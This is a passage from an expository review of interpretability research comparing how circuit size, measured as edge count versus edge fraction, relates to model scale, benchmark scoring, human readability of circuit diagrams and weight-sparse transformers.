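Other studies fix the fraction in advance. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for grammar and arithmetic in five models, including Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They define each circuit in three ways: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set that exceeds 85% faithfulness. Their main finding is that circuits for the same kind of ability resemble each other, even if the prompts look different. For example, the circuit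 for "2 * 1 + 3" resembles the one for the same sum written out in words.

By the standard formula, the 2.5% rule allows about 7,900 edges in Qwen3 1.7B and 50,600 in both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which have the same number of layers and heads. Under the 85% rule, a difference in circuit size between the 4B and 8B models would therefore look the same by count and by fraction, so comparing them helps separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of a larger graph.

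#### One circuit can hold several mechanisms

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) also fixes the fraction of edges, at 5%. This allows 1,625 edges in GPT-2 small, about 46,800 in Qwen2.5-7B and 79,600 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's experiments complicate any interpretation of circuit size, because a faithful circuit may contain more than one mechanism.

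One experiment searched for a single circuit using equal numbers of prompts from two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such mixture combined addition with entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The circuits found for each task alone did badly on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Of the mixed-prompt circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

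A circuit with 5% of Llama's edges was evidently large enough for two tasks, so we can infer little from its size about how many edges one mechanism needs.

Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied each task's wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object on a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

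If larger models used more separate mechanisms for the same task, a single circuit covering all of them would need more edges, even if no single mechanism were more complicated. The results do not clearly show that larger models do this. Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and continuing a repeated sequence, had the same ten pairs of variants in all three models. Circuits worked in both directions for three pairs in GPT-2 small, four in Llama-3.1-8B and five in Qwen2.5-7B. The larger models look slightly more uniform, but their circuits also had 29 to 49 times as many edges, which gives them more room to include whatever each variant needs.

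### The fractional axis of the MIB benchmark

MIB measures faithfulness at a fixed series of edge fractions and combines the results into scores for the whole curve. One score is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. Another, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Lower is better for this score, which penalizes a circuit equally for performing better or worse than the full model by the same amount.

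The smallest fraction, 0.1% of edges, is 32 edges in GPT-2 small and 1,593 in Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 small, 1,593 edges would be 4.9% of the graph, enough for Elimadi's standard model to pass 85% faithfulness on the indirect-object task. Because Llama-3-8B's circuit has 49 times as many edges at the same fraction, it may well be more faithful at that fraction even if Llama-3-8B needs many more edges to reach any given level of faithfulness.

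The axis also starts at too large a fraction to show very small circuits in large models. CodeLlama-13B's 1,041-edge circuit, which is 0.027% of the model's edges, would fall below the first point. If a model of that size reached high faithfulness with a thousand edges on a MIB task, its curve would be high from the start, and readers could not tell whether the circuit needed 100 edges or 3,000.

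If the score is the area under the faithfulness curve over edge fractions from 0 to 1, circuits with less than 1% of the graph's edges can change it by at most 0.01, as long as their faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. In Llama-3-8B, these include every circuit of up to about 15,900 edges. Most of the score depends on circuits with tens or hundreds of thousands of edges, which nobody could examine edge by edge.

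In Elimadi's data, which model does better depends on the scale of the axis. Elimadi computed the area under each curve with edge count on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 16 to 32 edges is as wide as the step from 8,000 to 16,000. The standard model did better, with an area of 0.87 against 0.60 for the adversarially trained model. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, the same measurements put the adversarially trained model ahead, with an average distance from perfect faithfulness of about 0.036 against 0.056 for the standard model. The ranking reverses because the logarithmic axis gives much of its weight to circuits of fewer than 500 edges, where the standard model is usually ahead, while the linear axis gives nearly all of its weight to circuits of more than 1,000 edges, where the standard model is behind.

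MIB still serves its main purpose of comparing discovery methods on the same model and task, because all the methods use the same graph and a given fraction always means the same number of edges. A difference in scores between GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B is much harder to interpret, since the same fraction gives circuits of very different sizes in the two models.

### Choosing the best of ten circuits

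The curves discussed so far average over many prompts. Wu and Barez instead trace a curve for each question and then average the curves. With their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, we can compare two Llama models on one subject.

They replace the recovered share of the logit difference with a score that cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Let b be the full model's result on the question, b′ its result on the corrupted question and m the circuit's result. The score is

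1 − |b − m| / |b − b′|, or 0 if this is negative

On one marketing question, the model's result (b) was −0.04, the corrupted result (b′) was −0.16 and the circuit's result (m) was 0.10, all measured as differences in probability. The new score is 0 because the circuit's result is further from the model's than the corrupted result is. The recovered share was 215%, which makes the circuit look excellent.

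Their method, best-of-N sampling, works as follows:

1. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores every edge ten times, once for the original and once for each paraphrase.
3. Each set of scores produces one circuit of the chosen size.
4. All ten circuits answer the original question, and the method keeps the one with the highest score.

The table compares this with plain EAP-IG, which uses only the original question. The Llama-3.2-1B figures are averages over MMLU questions, and results were similar in all nine subjects tested.

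| Model | Score of the best of ten, 5,000 edges | Edge fraction | Plain EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.6 | 1.3% | needs 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | about 0.4 | 0.3% | does not reach 0.4 even with 300,000 edges (18.8%) |

In both models, the change of method makes a difference of at least 40-fold in the number of edges.

#### Does the selection flatter the result?

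Wu and Barez choose the best circuit by its score on a question and then report that same score. This would raise the score somewhat even if paraphrases carried no useful information. If each of ten unrelated circuits had a 10% chance of doing well on a question, the chance that at least one did well would be 65%. The test is also lenient because the circuit only has to match one number on one prompt, whereas an ordinary task circuit has to work on hundreds of prompts.

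In Wu and Barez's controls on astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges. Complete failures also tend to score between 0.1 and 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so luck alone does not explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges. In a closer control, they added random noise to the original edge scores, built ten circuits and kept the best. This also produced some small, faithful circuits, though fewer than paraphrasing did. The gain therefore comes partly from having several attempts near a good ranking and partly from the paraphrases.

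Some evidence also suggests that a high score reflects the model's real computation. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, Wu and Barez took the best and the worst of ten circuits and switched off the gender-related features they identified in each. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst, although the score had not been chosen to predict this effect. On indirect object identification, seven 500-edge circuits, built from one question, five rewordings and the whole dataset, had 66 edges in common. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of each circuit still varied with the wording.

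If a circuit of 5,000 edges reproduces most of the model's preference on a question, then such a circuit exists, however many others the researchers tried first. The selection matters more for the claim that the circuit describes how the model handles that question in general. Testing the circuit on paraphrases that weren't used to select it would be a more demanding check.

#### The two Llama models on the same subject

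Both models answered the astronomy questions. With 5,000 edges, the circuits scored about 0.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.4 in Llama-3-8B. Selection among ten circuits was the same for both models, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The larger model apparently needs more than 5,000 edges to reach 0.6, so the required edge count rises with model size.

The edge fraction could still rise or fall with model size. In Llama-3-8B, the larger model, 1.3% of the graph is about 20,600 edges. If its circuits reach a faithfulness of 0.6 with fewer edges than that, the fraction falls with size. If they need more, its circuits are larger in both edge count and fraction. A headline of "0.3% instead of 1.3%" compares the two models at 5,000 edges and omits that the larger model's faithfulness is lower there.

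### The direction of change with size

The animacy circuits give the broadest comparison of edge counts at a common target. As the graph grows from GPT-2 small to Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the edge fraction falls at each step, while the edge count rises at all but the last. Relative to GPT-2 small, the growth exponents are 0.95 for Gemma, 0.84 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen, so the fraction barely falls with graph size for Gemma but falls steeply for Qwen.

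A straight line through all four models on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 0.58. Without Qwen, the slope is 0.83. CodeLlama-13B's graph is 119 times as large as GPT-2 small's. For a graph of that size, the first slope predicts a circuit with 16 times as many edges as GPT-2 small's, and the second predicts one with 53 times as many. Leaving out Qwen therefore more than triples the prediction. The four models also come from different developers and were trained on different data.

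Both slopes are well above the 0.21 obtained by comparing Edge Pruning circuits in GPT-2 small and CodeLlama-13B. The tasks differ, but the difference in methods may matter more. A curve shows the smallest circuit that a method found at each faithfulness level, and a smaller one may exist. If EAP-IG ranks edges less accurately in larger models, it will have to include more unnecessary edges there to capture the ones that matter, and the edge count will rise even if the smallest sufficient circuit stays the same size. This is a realistic concern because plain EAP-IG overestimated the number of edges needed in the Llama results by a factor of 40 or more. Attribution-based exponents could therefore be too high.

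The upper end of the curve is the least understood. The comparisons across several models stop at about 85% faithfulness, where Elimadi's two versions of GPT-2 small were still tied. Above that level, the standard model needed 16 times as many edges to gain another ten points. It is unknown whether the range that requires so many extra edges becomes longer or shorter in larger models, and the answer could change the exponent considerably. A direct way to find out would be to trace one task through several models of the same family and report the edge counts at 80%, 90% and 95%.

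## Which number matters for human understanding

How hard a circuit is to read depends mostly on how many edges it has. The CodeLlama-13B circuits contain a several times smaller fraction of their model's edges than the sparsest GPT-2 circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues drew, but only the GPT-2 circuits fit on a page. The edge fraction is a better measure of how much of the model a researcher can leave out. Neither number measures how many separate functions the edges perform, which may matter more than either.

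### What researchers managed to draw and read

Bhaskar and colleagues printed diagrams of two GPT-2 small circuits, one for greater-than and one for gendered pronouns. They chose two of their sparsest circuits because the typical ones had too many edges for a figure of reasonable size. The greater-than circuit keeps 0.23% of the graph's edges, or about 75, and the pronoun circuit keeps 0.21%, or about 68.

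Both circuits are less faithful than the larger ones. The pronoun circuit is right on 55% of prompts, while guessing randomly between "he" and "she" would be right on 50%. The greater-than circuit does better, but its KL divergence from the full model is 0.40, and its ranking of the 100 possible two-digit endings only partly matches the model's, scoring 0.71 where 1 means the same order. A reader who understood every edge in these circuits would therefore understand an imperfect copy of GPT-2's behaviour.

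The CodeLlama circuits are sparser than both diagrams, at 99.96% and 99.97%, but they have 14 to 22 times as many edges. A CodeLlama circuit of 70 edges would need a sparsity of 99.998%. Bhaskar and colleagues call the whole circuit "too unwieldy to plot" and show one small region of the few-shot circuit, where they explain a pair of attention heads. The first is head 16 in layer 8 and the second is head 24 in layer 10. In an expression such as "True and False", they work as follows:

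1. At the operator "and", the first head attends to the token just before it, "True".
2. At the second operand, "False", the second head attends back to "and". Through its value input, it reads what the first head wrote there.

The position of "False" could then hold the operator and both operands, which is enough to work out the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression.

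The same attention pattern appears when the first operand is an expression. In "((True or False) and True) or False", the first head attends from the last "or" to the closing bracket before it. The model needs several steps to evaluate the bracket and may not have finished by layer 8. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the model guesses the bracket's value, continues with the guess and checks it later. This would let it handle both levels of the expression in parallel.

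They did not test the hypothesis, and attention patterns alone cannot settle it, because they show which positions a head attends to but not what information it moves. One test would replace the first head's output at "or" with its output for an expression whose bracket has the opposite value, and check whether the final answer changes as expected. A researcher would also have to find the components that correct a wrong guess. So far, the explanation covers one of the circuit's 1,464 edges.

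### How much of a network people can follow

Experiments on network diagrams suggest that page size is only part of the difficulty of drawing a thousand edges. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 42 diagrams to 22 people with a computer science background. The diagrams had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. For each one, participants were asked to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along it, but they could also answer "unsure".

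The table shows the size from which more than half of the answers were wrong or unsure.

| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

The number of nodes at the limit halves as the diagrams become denser, but the number of edges stays between 200 and 300. The sizes rose in steps of 25 nodes, so these limits are approximate. With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, about one answer in six was correct, no better than guessing among the six possible answers.

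Bhaskar and colleagues' two diagrams, with about 70 edges each, are well below the limit. GPT-2's 390-edge circuit for indirect object identification is above it. The largest diagram in the experiment had 1,050 edges, about as many as the 1,041 in CodeLlama's instruction circuit.

The experiment also helps explain why a short path can be hard to follow in a large circuit. The total number of edges accounted for 70% of the variation in difficulty between diagrams, while the length and straightness of the correct path were poor predictors on their own. Participants probably had to rule out many wrong paths. Pupil dilation and most measures of brain activity rose with difficulty but fell on the hardest diagrams, which Yoghourdjian and colleagues interpret as people giving up.

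These limits apply to a single static picture. Participants could not filter the diagram or highlight a node's neighbours, and they had one task. A researcher who studies a circuit for weeks can use software that shows one component's edges at a time, and the layers of a transformer give the diagram a natural order, so the researcher could trace paths through more than 300 edges. The researcher would also have to find out what information each edge carries. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on network diagrams, reports that studies rarely test the limits of readable size directly. Software helps more with seeing a diagram's elements than with understanding them, and the survey notes that people may be able to see every element and still lack the mental resources to make sense of the diagram.

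#### Length and new concepts

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested written explanations instead of diagrams. The study recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions. Each explanation was a list of rules that a fictional system used to recommend food or medicine for aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the situation would affect it.

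In two of the experiments, the rule list had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time participants took to answer correctly, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. In two other experiments, the list introduced one, three or five new concepts, combinations of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. Each new concept added about six seconds, and this effect was significant in both settings. Neither length nor new concepts significantly affected accuracy, possibly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

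If the same holds for circuits, a long list of similar edges would be easier to understand than a shorter list in which every edge does something new. But the experiments may exaggerate the difference, because participants could skim the lines for the rule that applied but had to use every new concept to get the answer. A reader cannot skip any edges in a circuit that has no superfluous ones, so each edge may take more effort to understand than a line did.

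The absolute times do not carry over to circuit research. Participants took seconds or minutes to answer a typical question, but they were given a complete and correct explanation of about ten lines or fewer, whereas interpretability researchers have to work out the explanation themselves.

### What each number measures

The case for using the edge count is that a full explanation of a circuit has to account for every edge. For each one, a researcher has to say what the sending component writes, which part of it the receiving component uses, and how that affects the answer. If an edge takes about the same work to explain in every model, explaining CodeLlama's 1,041-edge circuit takes about 2.7 times as much work as explaining GPT-2's 390-edge circuit. The millions of edges outside the circuit add nothing to this work once the search has removed them.

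The count is misleading when most of the computation happens inside the components. The three-edge circuit for indirect object identification, mentioned earlier, is easy to read but does not explain how GPT-2 small chooses the name. The circuit passes through an entire MLP block of 3,072 neurons, and the edges do not show what those neurons do. Dividing the block into neurons would show more of the mechanism but add many edges to the circuit.

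The edge fraction measures how far a search has narrowed down which edges matter. Before the search, any of CodeLlama's 3.9 million edges might have mattered. The instruction circuit keeps about one in 3,700 of them, compared with one in 83 for GPT-2's 390-edge circuit. The fraction is useful to someone who wants to know where to monitor or edit a model but does not need to understand every step.

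Researchers also need the fraction to judge whether two circuits overlap more than chance would predict. Two random circuits of 1,041 edges would share, on average, about 33 edges in GPT-2 small but only 0.3 in CodeLlama-13B. The same number of shared edges is therefore much stronger evidence of a common mechanism in the larger model.

If a circuit is a small fraction of the model, readers may wrongly conclude that the model has a separate part for the task. For example, the circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found consisted largely of general-purpose components.

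Li and Subramani also built circuits from single MLP neurons. These were much more task-specific, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons varied from prompt to prompt. With 10% of neurons kept per prompt, those that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components. The recurring neurons are therefore between 0.39% and 0.78% of all neurons, or roughly 900 to 1,800 in the model with the fewest neurons (229,376). So even a small, task-specific fraction of a model can contain over a thousand neurons to explain.

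Researchers also have to account for the edges outside a circuit, because these still carry any information common to the clean and corrupted prompts. In an example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a model has to track whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. The paper reports that such patching made good scores easier to reach but gave unsatisfying circuits.

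### The number of bits needed to specify a circuit

One measure that uses both numbers is the amount of information needed to say which edges are in the circuit. Suppose that a graph has E edges and that every circuit of k edges is equally likely. A description then has to single out one of the possible selections of k edges from E. When k is much smaller than E, there are roughly (eE/k)^k of them, where e is about 2.718. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of this:

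bits ≈ k · log₂(eE/k)

Since the edge fraction f is k/E, the formula equals k · (1.44 + log₂(1/f)). At a fixed fraction, the number of bits is proportional to the edge count k. The fraction enters only through the logarithm, so halving it at a fixed count adds one bit per edge.

The table gives the formula's results for GPT-2's 390-edge circuit and the two CodeLlama circuits. It also includes two hypothetical CodeLlama circuits, one with the same edge count as the GPT-2 circuit and one with the same fraction.

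| Circuit | Edges | Bits per edge | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 390 | 7.8 | 3,050 |
| CodeLlama-13B, same count (hypothetical) | 390 | 14.7 | 5,740 |
| CodeLlama-13B, instruction prompt | 1,041 | 13.3 | 13,850 |
| CodeLlama-13B, few-shot prompt | 1,464 | 12.8 | 18,760 |
| CodeLlama-13B, same fraction (hypothetical) | 46,500 | 7.8 | 364,000 |

The instruction circuit takes about 4.5 times as many bits to describe as the GPT-2 circuit. Its higher edge count accounts for a factor of 2.7, and its lower edge fraction accounts for the other factor of 1.7. At a given count, a lower fraction makes the description longer because each edge has to be picked out from more alternatives. So 99.97% sparsity does not mean that the circuit is simple to describe. When a larger fraction means more edges, however, it makes the description longer, as the last row shows.

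The formula measures how long a list of the circuit's components would be, not how hard the circuit is to explain. At eight bits per character, 13,850 bits is about 1,700 characters of text, which anyone could read in a few minutes. But the reader would not learn from the list what any component does, and one attention head in CodeLlama-13B has about 2.6 million weights.

The assumption that all circuits of a given size are equally likely also ignores regular structure, which can make a circuit much easier to describe without changing its edge count or fraction. For example, the 1,041 edges might link 26 heads almost completely with each other, the input and the output. Naming the 26 heads would then take about 190 bits and naming the 39 missing connections about 240, for a total of roughly 430 bits instead of 13,850.

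### Many edges with one role

A critic could argue that neither number is right because many edges may do the same job. In Llama-7B's circuit for tracking objects, for example, up to 925 edges link four groups of heads in a chain that ends at the output. But if all the heads in a group do the same thing, there are only four links to explain.

Suppose a larger model uses the same groups but has twice as many heads in each. The number of edges between one group and the next could then quadruple, although the explanation stays the same. If each group grows in proportion to the number of heads in the model, the edge count grows as fast as the graph. The growth exponent would then be 1, which looks like the worst case for human understanding, even though the number of roles would be constant. Conversely, a larger model could use the same number of edges for a greater variety of roles.

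Lage and colleagues found that new concepts take people more time than extra lines, which lends this argument some support. But they also found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Grouping edges into named roles shortens the explanation, but readers still have to learn the names and look up their meanings.

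Roles might also be more stable than edges. In Bhaskar and colleagues' repeated runs on GPT-2, equally faithful circuits shared only some of their edges. If the edges that differ are interchangeable members of the same groups, the runs found the same mechanism with different parts. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant, but they did not compare roles across the runs.

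The main difficulty is that researchers have no agreed way to count roles. Two heads may behave alike on one task and differently on another, and a single head may have several roles. The count also depends on how broadly a researcher defines a role, since "moves information between tokens" would describe almost every attention head. In Li and Subramani's case study of Llama-3.2-3B, the few heads shared by all the task circuits had general-purpose roles, which explain little about any one task.

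To show that several heads share one role, a researcher would have to show that one head can replace another, or that a single simplified component can replace the group. Until someone does this for a large circuit, the edge count is the more cautious estimate of the work needed to understand it, because it does not assume that any edges are duplicates.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

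Researchers at OpenAI trained models to have small circuits, rather than looking for them in an ordinary model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, describes transformers in which most weights are zero, and in the sparsest only about one in 1,000 is nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

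The paper measures interpretability mainly by counting edges, but its nodes are much smaller than attention heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one number in a head's query, key or value vector), or a point where a component reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes, so these counts are not comparable with the 1,041 edges in CodeLlama-13B, where each edge carries a whole vector.

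The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They replaced the other nodes' activations with their averages over the training data and counted the edges among the nodes that remained.

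#### Size compared with dense models

When a sparse and an ordinary dense model predicted text equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, at every level of task loss. Part of the difference may arise because the paper's search removes nodes, not individual edges. In a dense model nearly every weight is nonzero, so keeping nodes in two connected layers also keeps all the edges between those nodes, including edges the task does not need. Pruning edges directly, a goal the paper lists for future work, could shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

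Adding nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed makes the model more capable but its circuits larger. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves its text prediction and makes its circuits smaller. According to the paper, the wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more places to put them. The number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero grows roughly as their number times the logarithm of the total number of weights, the same pattern as in the formula for circuits.

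Larger sparse models have circuits with fewer edges in absolute terms, which would be a negative growth exponent in ordinary models. But the result does not predict how circuits grow in ordinary models, because those gain nonzero weights as they get larger. The sparse models are also small, with about 0.9 to 15 million nonzero weights in the main comparison, and the paper says that keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

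#### What researchers understood by hand

Because circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, the researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
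2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text to measure how deeply the lists are nested, and another checks whether this average exceeds a threshold. This explanation implies that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The researchers confirmed this in the full model, and they also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an extra open bracket in an earlier comment. Correctly predicting how the full model behaves on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a small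 circuit alone.

The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was harder to explain completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the explanations of such behaviours partial but predictive.

The first two circuits also show that a smaller fraction can make a circuit harder to find. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its main parts to the rest of the network, while the bracket circuit uses four of the 283 edges connected to its channels. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but the bracket circuit would probably be difficult to trace because there are so many other edges to rule out.

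At nine edges a day, explaining CodeLlama's 1,041 edges would take 116 working days. That estimate could be far too low, because each edge carries a vector instead of a single number, or too high, if many edges have the same role. In the bracket circuit, for example, attention in layer 3 appeared to amplify a signal that layer 2 had already written. Removing the layer 3 contribution raised the model's loss on the Python code used for training by 0.004, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the researchers treated the two nodes as one. They warn that merging nodes can hide a node's other roles, and the remaining 0.0007 increase suggests that the two signals are not quite identical.

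#### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the comparison with new models and three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, but only some sparse models did on the third. The post then tests whether the small circuits reflect what the models actually do.

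One test applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Searching through enough possible circuits can therefore produce a small one that the model never used.

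A second test used sentences with two people, in which a pronoun had to match the first person's gender. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those same-gender prompts, so it must have used a different method. Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned circuit than in the full model, so a role identified in a circuit may not exist in the full model.

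The post attributes part of the problem to a step at the end of the model that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what components write to the stream, so this step amplifies what is left, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. Keeping the scale at the full model's value made the circuits much larger but did not always make them generalise better. The post set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but concludes that replacing them with averages might have been more faithful. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have had about 100 nodes instead of 10.
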